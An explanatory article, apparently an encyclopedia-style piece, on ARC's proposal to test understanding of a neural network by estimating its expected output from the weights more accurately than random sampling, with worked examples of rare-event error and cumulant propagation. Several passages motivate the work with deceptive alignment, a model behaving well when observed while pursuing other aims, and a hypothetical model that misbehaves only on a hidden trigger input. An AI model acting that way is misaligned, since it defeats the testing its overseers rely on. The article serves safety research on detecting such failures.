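# Beating black-box sampling as a test of understanding a neural network

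## Predicting a network by running it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. During training, an algorithm starts with random values for the numbers in those steps, called weights, and gradually adjusts them until the network does well at some task. Anyone who has the weights can compute exactly what the network does on any one input. It is much harder to know why the network does that, or how it will behave across untried inputs, and researchers disagree about what would count as knowing this.

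One proposed test, which is measurable, is that people understand a network if they can predict its average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, stated the idea most precisely in November 2025 with its "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that such prediction is possible for every kind of network, given a short explanation of the weights. The test is harder to pass when random sampling is more accurate.

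### Networks and their expected output

Most of the results so far concern a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, every unit (or "neuron") multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. If W₁, W₂ and so on stand for the tables of weights, an MLP with two hidden layers is

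M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

with no ReLU after the last step. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define their networks this way and give every layer the same width. At width 256 with four hidden layers that makes five tables of 256 by 256, or 327,680 weights. Large language models have billions.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to run by hand. Let the first hidden neuron have weights 3 and 1, the second have weights 1 and 1, and the output have weights 2 and 5. On the input (1, −2), the hidden neurons' weighted sums are 1 and −1. ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged and turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2.

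The expected output is the average of the output over a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues use the standard normal distribution, in which each input number comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights stay fixed while the inputs vary. (Much of the theory of random networks, those with freshly drawn and untrained weights, does the reverse: it fixes an input and averages over the weights. That yields facts about networks in general, where the question here is about one network in particular.)

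The little network's expected output is about 5.34, although its output on the average input, (0, 0), is 0. Without ReLU, the two would be equal. ReLU sets the negative half of each hidden neuron's bell curve to zero and keeps the positive half, so every hidden neuron has a positive average. For a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, that average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The two standard deviations here are √10 and √2, and weighting the resulting averages by the output weights gives the expected output.

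So one can calculate the exact answer for this network without running it. This method requires the inputs to each hidden neuron to follow a perfect bell curve, which they no longer do after the first ReLU. The activations are lopsided and correlated, and the next layer mixes them. There is no simple formula for networks with several layers.

Many questions about a network are questions about an average. The loss that training reduces is an average. So is the probability of an event, which is the average of a function that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Wu and colleagues turn the average output of some of their networks into a probability by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The case that motivates the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also a probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes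 a hypothetical detector that marks each output of an AI model as catastrophic (1) or not (0), so the average output of the model and detector together is the probability of catastrophe.

### What sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate a network's expected output is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. This is called black-box sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the method for the new electronic computers in the 1940s, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested naming it after the casino, according to *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation, or, "Monte Carlo"* (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University course handout.

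How wrong will the estimate be? Suppose the output has variance V over the input distribution, and take N independent samples. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the N outputs has variance NV. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N², which leaves V/N. The estimate is also right on average, with no lean to either side, so this variance is the whole of the mean squared error:

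mean squared error = V/N.

The typical error is the square root of that, √(V/N), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. For the hand-sized network above, V is about 57. An estimate from a hundred runs will typically miss the true value of 5.34 by about 0.75, one from ten thousand runs by about 0.075, and one from a million by about 0.0075.

Computation is easiest to count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single multiplication or addition. One run of an MLP takes about two FLOPs per weight. *Problem Setup*, written by the competition platform AIcrowd for a 2026 contest it ran with ARC on this estimation problem, puts one run of a network of width 256 and depth 8 at about a million FLOPs. An accuracy of 1% takes roughly 10,000 runs, or about 10 billion FLOPs. One more digit of accuracy would take about a trillion. With enough computation, sampling can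 be as accurate as desired. The contest's reference answers, used to score entries, also came from sampling, with a billion runs per network. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* reports an output variance of about 0.18, which leaves a mean squared error of about 0.0000000002.

Wu and colleagues divide every mean squared error by V before comparing methods. Sampling with N runs then has an error of exactly 1/N for any network, so another method using the same amount of computation must have an error below 1/N to beat it.

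### Rare events

The picture changes when the quantity of interest is a small probability. Let an event have probability p. The 0-or-1 function that marks it has variance p(1 − p), so N samples give a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event this number is always small, and that is misleading. An error of one in ten thousand is excellent if the truth is one in ten and useless if the truth is one in a million. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, accordingly measure accuracy relative to the probability itself. Dividing the typical error by p gives

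relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

The table below gives the numbers for N = 10,000 runs. The last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce the relative error to 3%, found by solving the formula for N.

| Probability of the event | Expected occurrences in 10,000 runs | Relative error | Runs needed for 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 1.1 million |
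| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 11 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1,000% | 1.1 billion |

When p is one in a million and the relative error is 1,000%, about 99 of every 100 batches of 10,000 runs contain no occurrence and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the remaining batches contain one occurrence and give an estimate of one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times too high. No batch of this size can give an estimate close to p. The experimenter also gets no warning when the estimate is zero. The margin of error is usually calculated from the spread of the results, and 10,000 zeros have no spread, so the calculated margin is zero too. In the lecture slides *Rare event simulation*, Tuffin gives this as the usual outcome of sampling directly for a rare event.

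For an event with small probability p, the number of runs needed grows like 1/p. A billion runs is feasible for a small MLP, as the contest's reference answers show, but much less practical for a large language model when each answer must be carefully checked. Yet a one-in-a-million event still matters in a widely used system, because it would occur about a thousand times in a billion requests.

When p is below about 1/N, always answering "zero" has a lower squared error than sampling, as Wu and colleagues point out, even though it requires no knowledge of the network. Its squared error is p², compared with p(1 − p)/N for sampling. In the one-in-a-million case, its error is a hundred times smaller.

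### Why sampling makes a natural yardstick

Despite this weakness, sampling is hard to beat. It works on any network that can be run, however complicated its architecture or weights, and its error depends on the network only through V. *Monte Carlo and quasi-Monte Carlo methods* (Caflisch, 1998) compares it with the textbook alternative of evaluating a function at the points of a regular grid. Even the coarsest grid needs two values per input, which means over a million points for 20 inputs. For the 256 inputs of the MLPs above, the number of points would have 78 digits. The error of sampling shrinks at the same rate for 256 inputs as for one.

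It also needs no insight. Whoever does the sampling learns that the average is 5.34 and nothing about why. That makes it a sensible zero point for a scale of understanding, because whatever accuracy sampling reaches is accuracy available to a person who has understood nothing. And its price is known in advance: a budget of so many FLOPs buys so many runs, and V/N gives the accuracy they will deliver. (Statisticians have cleverer ways to choose samples, which need fewer runs, but plain random sampling is the usual standard.)

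Sampling requires only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, which anyone using a language model through a website has. White-box access means having the weights as well, and so being able to read every activation and alter any part of the calculation. A model's developer has it, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. AIcrowd and ARC built their contest on this difference. Entrants receive the weights, and the organisers expect an algorithm that exploits them to do better than one that only observes outputs. But a person can have all 327,680 weights of a small MLP, in a file of about a megabyte, and run the network a million times without understanding it. Beating sampling is meant to show that someone has used the weights for more than running the network.

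### Testing for understanding

This kind of test defines understanding operationally, by something a person or an algorithm can do and others can measure, regardless of whether anyone feels they understand. School exams also work this way and fail in the same two ways.

An estimator can pass the test without understanding the network. For example, always answering "zero" for rare events can give a low squared error, so a low error on a single question is weak evidence of understanding. ARC raises another example against its own first draft of the principle. That draft lets the estimator receive an explanation of the network, but it doesn't prevent the "explanation" from being the answer itself, worked out beforehand. The estimator could then copy that number and score perfectly. The natural fix is to ask many questions that the estimator cannot foresee, and ARC adopts a version of this.

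The other is the false failure, where the candidate understands the network but fails the test. Suppose we want to know how often one chess-playing network beats another. Playing ten thousand games and counting only wins and losses would estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. An expert who had studied both networks and could explain their strengths and weaknesses would be lucky to come within five points. By the sampling test, the expert doesn't understand the networks well enough. This may mean that the test is too harsh, or that the expert's knowledge has large gaps. Wu and colleagues lean toward the second view. They expect that reasoning about the rules and strategies could in principle estimate the win rate well without playing any games, and they call the conjecture that implies this bold.

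A false pass is the dangerous mistake when the test is used to decide whether a powerful system is safe to release. False failures also do damage if a research field uses the test to choose what to work on, because they steer researchers away from methods that were helping them understand networks.

The test matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts and the connections between them to work out what the network computes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field's ambition as a complete account of that computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. They also call for the field to set standards, which would need a criterion for when an account is good enough.

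There are four competing criteria for understanding a network. Under the prediction criterion, which is ARC's, someone understands a network when they can estimate its expected output from the weights at least as well as sampling does with the same compute. Under the compression criterion, they understand it when they can describe it much more briefly than by listing its weights. Under the causal criterion, they understand it when they can correctly predict what will change if somebody alters part of its internal state. Under the faithfulness criterion, an explanation amounts to understanding only if it reflects what the network actually computes, no matter how plausible it sounds or how well it fits the outputs.

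## The proposal: understanding as estimating without sampling

ARC's criterion comes out of a plan for making AI models safer. The Alignment Research Center imagines a developer who has an AI model and the catastrophe detector described earlier. The developer searches for the kinds of input on which catastrophe is most likely, trains the model to make it less likely there, and searches again. Two things can go wrong. A model cleverer than the detector could fool it. And every round needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which sampling can't supply once catastrophes are rare enough. (Nor can the developer just run the detector on every output after release, because a careful detector may cost far more to run than the model.)

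To handle cases where the detector is fooled, ARC hopes to use "mechanistic anomaly detection", which would flag an output that looks harmless for an unusual reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC (2026) doubts that anyone there can yet explain how this would work. The matching sampling principle concerns the estimate.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose someone has studied the detector and found that it fires only when an output meets three separate conditions. Suppose also that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the model and its inputs makes the three independent. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the three probabilities:

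10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

ARC puts the cost of this estimate at about 3 million runs, a million for each condition. Sampling the detector's verdict directly would take about 10¹⁸. At a thousand runs a second, that is 50 minutes against some 30 million years. (A million runs will turn up each condition only about once, so these are the costs of getting the order of magnitude right. Pinning each probability down to within 10% would take 100 million runs apiece, which hardly dents the comparison.)

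The estimate needs fewer runs than sampling only because it treats the three conditions as independent. If they in fact coincide once in a trillion runs, catastrophe is a million times more likely than estimated, even though each condition still holds one time in a million. Testing 3 million runs will almost certainly show no coincidence. Only facts about how the model and the detector work can rule out such a correlation.

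Sampling cannot find some dangerous inputs. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found, and ARC considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains those factors. The developer would want to train this behaviour away, but nobody can write down an input that triggers it. An estimate based on the model's structure might still detect the danger. According to Winer, the main advantage over black-box testing is that the developer does not need an example of the catastrophe.

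### The matching sampling principle

The detector with three conditions is a convenient case, as ARC acknowledges, and real networks will have much more complicated structure. The principle is a conjecture that something similar is possible for all of them. ARC builds up to it from a simpler version:

For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π, no longer than O(|θ|), such that, for every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator

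1. runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),
2. has a squared error of at most ε² times the output's variance: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], and
3. is mechanistic.

An architecture is a network's layout without its weights, for example "an MLP of width 256 with four hidden layers". The parameters θ are the weights, and M_θ is the network with those weights. The input x is a string of random bits. This still allows realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals for an image classifier, because M can include a generator that makes them from random bits.

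The tolerance ε corresponds to a number of runs, N = 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and its squared error may be at most V/10,000, which is what sampling would achieve. For the two-neuron network of the previous section, the estimate would have to be within about 0.075 of the true value.

O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of", so an estimator that always took five times as long as sampling to reach the same accuracy would satisfy the principle. But it would lose to sampling in a contest that counted FLOPs.

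The order of the clauses also matters. The estimator comes first, so a single algorithm has to work for every network with the given architecture. The explanation, or advice, comes after the weights and before the tolerance, so it can be specific to one network, but the same advice has to work at every level of accuracy.

ARC requires the advice to be short partly for a practical reason, which is that it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights during training, using a similar amount of compute per step. The other reason is philosophical. ARC would call it an "outrageous coincidence" if an object contained much more non-redundant structure than its own description has room for.

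Under the principle, good advice only has to exist, though ARC has another version in which an algorithm must produce it during the training run. The estimator doesn't have to check the advice either. ARC would rather trust it, because checking looks hopeless in at least one case. Suppose a training algorithm tries a great many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The extreme average comes from the selection, and nothing in the structure of the weights accounts for it. Someone who watched the search can report that it happened but can't give a short proof. ARC thinks an estimator able to verify its advice would need |θ| times as long. For the small MLP with 327,680 weights, that would raise a budget of 10,000 runs to more than 3 billion.

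ARC means "every architecture" literally. It applies the principle to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer whose "parameters" can encode any program, and cuts the run off after a million steps. An estimator for that machine would yield one for every other architecture, because rewriting a network as a program adds only a fixed amount to its length. So the principle is a conjecture about computation in general, and neural networks are the case that ARC cares about.

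### When the explanation contains the answer

This simpler version has the loophole mentioned earlier: the advice can be the expected output itself, for the estimator to copy.

ARC's repair rests on the thought that anyone who understands a network's structure should be able to answer many questions about it. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the random bits x, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for a context drawn at random. The error condition becomes

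E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error of sampling, averaged in the same way. For a pair of chess-playing networks, c might be a position and x the random choices that both sides make from there on, so each position needs its own estimate of who will win. The advice has to be written before the position is drawn. It can't list all the answers, because a context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and the advice for the small MLP can hold only a modest multiple of 327,680 numbers.

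ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts because accuracy in every context would be too strict a requirement. A context could encode a program that the network then runs. Since the advice can't depend on the context, the estimator would have to handle even the hardest such program without advice specific to it.

Because the bound applies to the average error, an estimator can meet it and still be completely wrong in rare contexts. For an output between 0 and 1 with an average variance of 0.1, the bound at ε = 0.01 allows an average squared error of 0.00001. An error of 1 in one context out of a million would contribute only a tenth of that. Anyone relying on the estimator to find rare failures would have to choose the distribution of contexts with those failures in mind.

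The repair also protects the principle better than it protects any single test. If a network's average output is the same in every context, the advice can still be just that one number. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, which also covers networks with endless different answers. But someone testing one particular network needs questions whose answers are too varied to store in a short table.

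### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, on average over its random draws. Without the third condition, the principle would be true but uninformative, so nearly all of its content depends on what "mechanistic" means. ARC says that it has no formal definition of the word, but that its opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide research.

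Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the expected output from the network's structure, where sampling infers it from observed cases. ARC's illustration is a network with n input bits. The advice contains a crude argument that the average output is 0, and nothing else of use. The estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

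100/2ⁿ.

The estimator has established the output on a hundred inputs. It keeps its original guess of 0 for all the others, since it has no structural reason to connect them with the hundred. With n = 100, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

This seems unreasonable, because a hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence that the network nearly always outputs 1, and if it always does, the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. ARC replies that there must be a short explanation for why a network always outputs 1, and that the estimator may return 1 once it is given that explanation. So a mechanistic estimator isn't necessarily accurate, and in this example the accuracy would have to come from better advice.

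Winer states the idea as a prohibition: never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, "for any object". The last three words rule out some indirect ways of relying on samples. If two neurons move together on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator may not conclude that they move together in general, even if it drew the samples from a carefully deduced model of an earlier layer's activations. It also may not build an elaborate object from the network by pure deduction and then average that object over a hundred samples.

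The rule is so strict because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. The cases a tester has examined would then differ systematically from the rest. Training has pushed the weights hard towards behaviour that looks good to people, and Winer thinks it could quite possibly produce a model that fools them. The world outside the model has not been optimised in this way, so Winer allows sampling to find out, say, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework or for advice about relationships. No one could deduce these frequencies from the weights either.

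ARC offers "no random sampling" as a rule of thumb for recognizing a mechanistic method, but says the rule isn't entirely correct. A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which parts of a network to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat those parts as representative of the rest.

Winer also associates the word with breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. A single neuron is too simple to produce deception by itself, but checking neurons one by one would miss deception that arose from their interaction. The pieces therefore have to be independent as well as simple, like the three conditions in the detector.

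### Counting prime factors

Winer's worked example uses number theory instead of a network. The task is to find the fraction of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Among the first ten, these are 1 (which has none), 4, 6, 9 and 10. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 when i has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. If S is the average of λ over the range, the fraction is (1 + S)/2.

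Suppose a sampler draws 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. The λ values add up to 40, so the sampler estimates S as 40/1,000, or 0.04, and the fraction as 52%.

A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so its first estimate of S is 0. Factorising the same 1,000 numbers replaces 1,000 guesses of 0 with known values and leaves the other billion guesses unchanged, so the new estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Sampling adds up the same 1,000 values but divides the total by 1,000 instead of 2³⁰.

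If λ behaved like a billion tosses of a fair coin, its total would typically be about √(2³⁰) = 32,768 away from zero, so S would be about 0.00003 away from zero. The opening guess of 0, which needs no factorising, would then be about as accurate as a sample of a billion numbers. The sampler with 1,000 numbers would typically be off by 0.03, an error a thousand times larger.

That comparison depends on the coin-toss picture, and Winer warns that the estimator could do terribly if its assumptions were false. In a June 2026 note to the example, Winer wrote that the half-and-half assumption is proved and that the lack of correlation is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

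The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out, is now a theorem. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

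But the theorem implies less than Winer's note suggests. It is equivalent to a bound given in *Siegel Zeros and Sarnak's Conjecture* (2021), that the sum of λ over the numbers up to x grows no faster than x^(1/2 + δ), for any δ above zero. This is very nearly the coin-toss rate, which is what the guess of 0 needs, though the bound contains an unspecified constant and so guarantees no particular figure at 2³⁰. The theorem also doesn't establish that the values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Chowla conjectured separately in 1965 that the products of the values of λ at numbers a fixed distance apart average out to zero. OpenAI has recently proved this for two values at a time, as Wang and Yi (2026) report in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*. For three or more, the results that Huo, Lian and Ouyang (2026) list in *Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over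 arbitrary rectangles* are all weaker, averaged forms of the conjecture.

The values of λ are not completely independent. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). If λ(991,332,184) = −1, then λ of half that number, 495,666,092, must be +1, so Winer is wrong to write that learning the first value would leave the guesses for other numbers unchanged. The error is harmless here because the two values cancel in the sum.

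It also shows how ARC expects such failures to go. The "uncorrelated" in the example is subjective. It describes how a clever gambler with limited computing time would bet, and Winer doesn't predict that mathematicians will one day prove independence. ARC claims that wherever the presumption fails, some argument describes the failure, and that the estimator can take that argument as advice, which can be as short as "doubling flips the sign".

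### Why structure should keep up with sampling

Random samples are very likely to be representative, whatever the network looks like inside, so it isn't obvious that deduction could compete with sampling for every network. ARC argues that it could, using the example of a circuit of logic gates that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A naive calculation, which treats the inputs to every gate as independent, gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect the difference.

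The gap is too large to be chance. If the circuit's outputs were 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated coin tosses, their average would be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of one half. Something about the circuit must cause the gap, and ARC considers two possibilities.

One source of error is that different gates can share inputs. In the small circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying these probabilities gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets and the circuit is true whenever all three bits are 1. Advice that identifies the shared input lets the estimator correct the figure without running the circuit.

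The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and a shortfall of one percentage point among them is ordinary chance variation. The shortfall has no explanation for the advice to include, but the advice should record that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer, whereas a sampler with 1,024 runs would typically miss by about 0.016. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and assumes the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then 0.011, compared with 0.022 for the sampler. Cases like this, where the gain is a modest factor of two, are why ARC's general claim is only to match sampling.

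So a deviation too large for chance has a structural cause that advice can identify, and whatever is left over is small enough to check or to treat as luck. ARC calls the underlying belief the no-coincidence principle. The belief is familiar in mathematics, but even if a cause exists, it is a large further step to claim that a short text can describe it in a form an algorithm can use in the time allowed. This step looks easy in the circuit example because the causes chosen there can be described in a sentence.

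ARC adds that if an estimator still loses to sampling when given advice, the advice must be an incomplete explanation. ARC could say this after any failure, so it can't count as evidence, which has to come from estimators that work. By mid-2026 there was little such evidence for networks with real structure. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

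ARC also cites an older argument from the essay *Worse Than Random* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If you know that a fixed procedure is so bad that choosing at random looks better, you can use the same knowledge to design a fixed procedure that beats both. For example, suppose a shopkeeper estimates average daily sales by looking at every seventh day, and so sees only Mondays. Picking days at random would fix this, but a shopkeeper who knows that sales depend on the day of the week can do better still by looking at equal numbers of each day.

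However, the shopkeeper has to know about weeks, while sampling's guarantee of V/N requires no such knowledge. Nobody knows in advance what corresponds to the week in a trained network. Under ARC's principle, the advice contains this missing knowledge, but we can't tell from Yudkowsky's argument how long the advice would be or how hard it would be to find.

### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC expects only an algorithm, not a person, to read the advice and make the estimate. It believes that networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complicated for people to grasp in full. It pictures the explanation as a text in a formal language, possibly as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. ARC wants a complete understanding of the network, which a human may never have, while most interpretability research aims for a partial one that people can grasp.

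The Riemann proof is a similar kind of text. Several independent programs have checked it, but people are still working out why it succeeds. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, and the version of 22 November 2026 still relies on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Unlike a proof checker, which is designed to reject false proofs, ARC's estimator can accept false advice and return a false estimate without warning.

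### From heuristic arguments to a benchmark

ARC worked on such estimates for years before it had a test for them. Its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* used the word "heuristic" for what ARC now calls "mechanistic". The title refers to mathematicians' habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, are a standard example. A number near n is prime with a probability of about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln n)², which predicts about 6,200 pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The presumption of independence fails because n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, and divisibility by 3, 5 and so on links them in similar ways. Correcting for those links raises the prediction to about 8,250,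 which is within about 1% of the true count, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

ARC says it was interested in such estimates but had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. During 2025 it reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling, and in November it published the matching sampling principle. Researchers could now take one kind of network at a time and determine, by proof or experiment, whether an estimator did as well as sampling. ARC started with random networks, where the weights serve as the random context and the estimator gets no advice. Much of the method already existed, because an appendix to the 2022 paper had introduced cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics of the activations through a network layer by layer.

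## How an estimate is computed from the weights

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with a few summary statistics of the input distribution and calculates how each layer in turn changes them. The statistics at the last layer include the average output. The hard part is deciding which statistics to keep, since a full description of how 256 neurons vary together is far too large to store, and averages alone can give badly wrong answers.

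### Why averages alone are not enough

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the simplest method, which keeps only averages and treats all quantities as unrelated. This naive calculation gave 1/16 instead of 1/8 for the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). With bits written as 0 and 1, AND is multiplication, so the circuit's output is the product of its two brackets.

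The missing ingredient is the covariance of the two brackets, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Writing E for an average,

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y].

So the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. To find the covariance of the brackets without listing all the cases, Christiano and colleagues use a rule for the covariance of a product with a third quantity:

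Cov(XY, Z) ≈ E[X] Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y] Cov(X, Z).

A fair bit has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. Applying the rule to the first bracket, x₁x₂, gives a covariance with x₂ of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Applying it again to the second bracket, x₂x₃, gives a covariance between the brackets of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The estimate is now 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is exact. In general the rule is only approximate, because it ignores any relation among X, Y and Z that their covariances don't capture.

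### Cumulants

Means and covariances are the first two orders of a longer sequence of statistics, the cumulants:

κ[X] = E[X]

κ[X, Y] = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y].

When X and Y are the same quantity, the second-order cumulant is its variance. The third-order cumulant is whatever remains of E[XYZ] once the lower orders have accounted for their share:

κ[X, Y, Z] = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − E[X]κ[Y, Z] − E[Y]κ[X, Z] − E[Z]κ[X, Y].

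Suppose X and Y are two coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. Someone who knew only the means and covariances would guess that XYZ averages zero.

When quantities jointly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), all their cumulants of third order and higher are zero. This suggests a default value of zero for any cumulant that a calculation needs but the estimator hasn't tracked. The default extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

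Christiano and colleagues defend treating untracked cumulants as zero only as better than nothing, and they found that it can produce impossible answers. In one version of their algorithm, the user supplies a list of cumulants to track as advice. Suppose A and B both average zero, and the list includes their covariance, which is 1, but not their variances. The average of (A − B)² is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). With the missing variances treated as zero, the estimate is −2, although a square can't be negative. Replacing every such estimate with zero would avoid this, but they consider that highly unsatisfying because it throws away the information behind the estimate, though they had no better fix in 2022.

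### From one layer to the next

For an MLP with standard normal inputs, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Start with the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are zero.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. The covariance of two weighted sums is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of their ingredients, each multiplied by the two weights involved. Third-order cumulants work the same way with triples and three weights. This step adds no error of its own.
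3. Pass the cumulants through ReLU. This step is approximate.
4. Repeat for each layer. After the last matrix, return the means.

To handle ReLU, treat each neuron's incoming sum Z as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[ReLU(Z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With μ = 0 this reduces to σ/√(2π), the formula used for the two-input network earlier.

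For the covariance of two neurons after ReLU, Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact formula as an infinite series. They wanted to know how uncertainty in a network's input spreads to its output, for uses such as autonomous vehicles. The first term of their series is

Φ(μ₁/σ₁) Φ(μ₂/σ₂) Cov(Z₁, Z₂).

Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a neuron's incoming sum is positive, in which case ReLU passes it through unchanged. To a first approximation, ReLU multiplies the covariance of two neurons' sums by the product of their probabilities of being positive. The later terms contain the square, cube and higher powers of the correlation between the two sums.

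Cumulants of third and higher order need a more general method. Wu and colleagues replace ReLU with a polynomial, because one can work out the cumulants of a polynomial from those of its ingredients. The polynomial comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a combination of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. Under the standard bell curve these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so adding a term never changes the coefficients already found. To find the coefficient of the kth polynomial, average the function times that polynomial over the bell curve, and divide by k!. For ReLU the first three terms are

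ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

At z = 2 and z = −2, the expansion is within 0.005 of the true values, 2 and 0. It gives 0.2 instead of 0 at z = 0, and 5.4 instead of 4 at z = 4, but a standard normal input is rarely that large. Averaged over standard normal inputs, its squared error is about 0.011, or 3% of the variance of ReLU's output. Each neuron has its own expansion, centred and scaled to match its mean and variance.

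### A network small enough to check

Consider a network with one standard normal input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output adds the hidden activations, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. Only one hidden neuron is ever above zero, so their sum is |x|, and the output is |x| − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its exact mean is

2[φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1))] = 2(0.2420 − 0.1587) = 0.1666.

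Cumulant propagation computes a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341 for each hidden neuron, without using the shortcut through |x|. The incoming sum at the output therefore has a mean of 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If the hidden neurons were independent, the sum's variance would be 0.682, and the formula for the mean of ReLU would give an estimate of 0.238.

The two neurons aren't independent, because one is always zero when the other is active. The average of their product is 0, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding twice this covariance lowers the variance of the sum to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153.

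We can measure the accuracy of each estimate by the number of random runs needed to match it. The network's output has a variance of 0.123, so the average of N runs has a mean squared error of 0.123/N. We find N by setting this equal to the squared error of the estimate.

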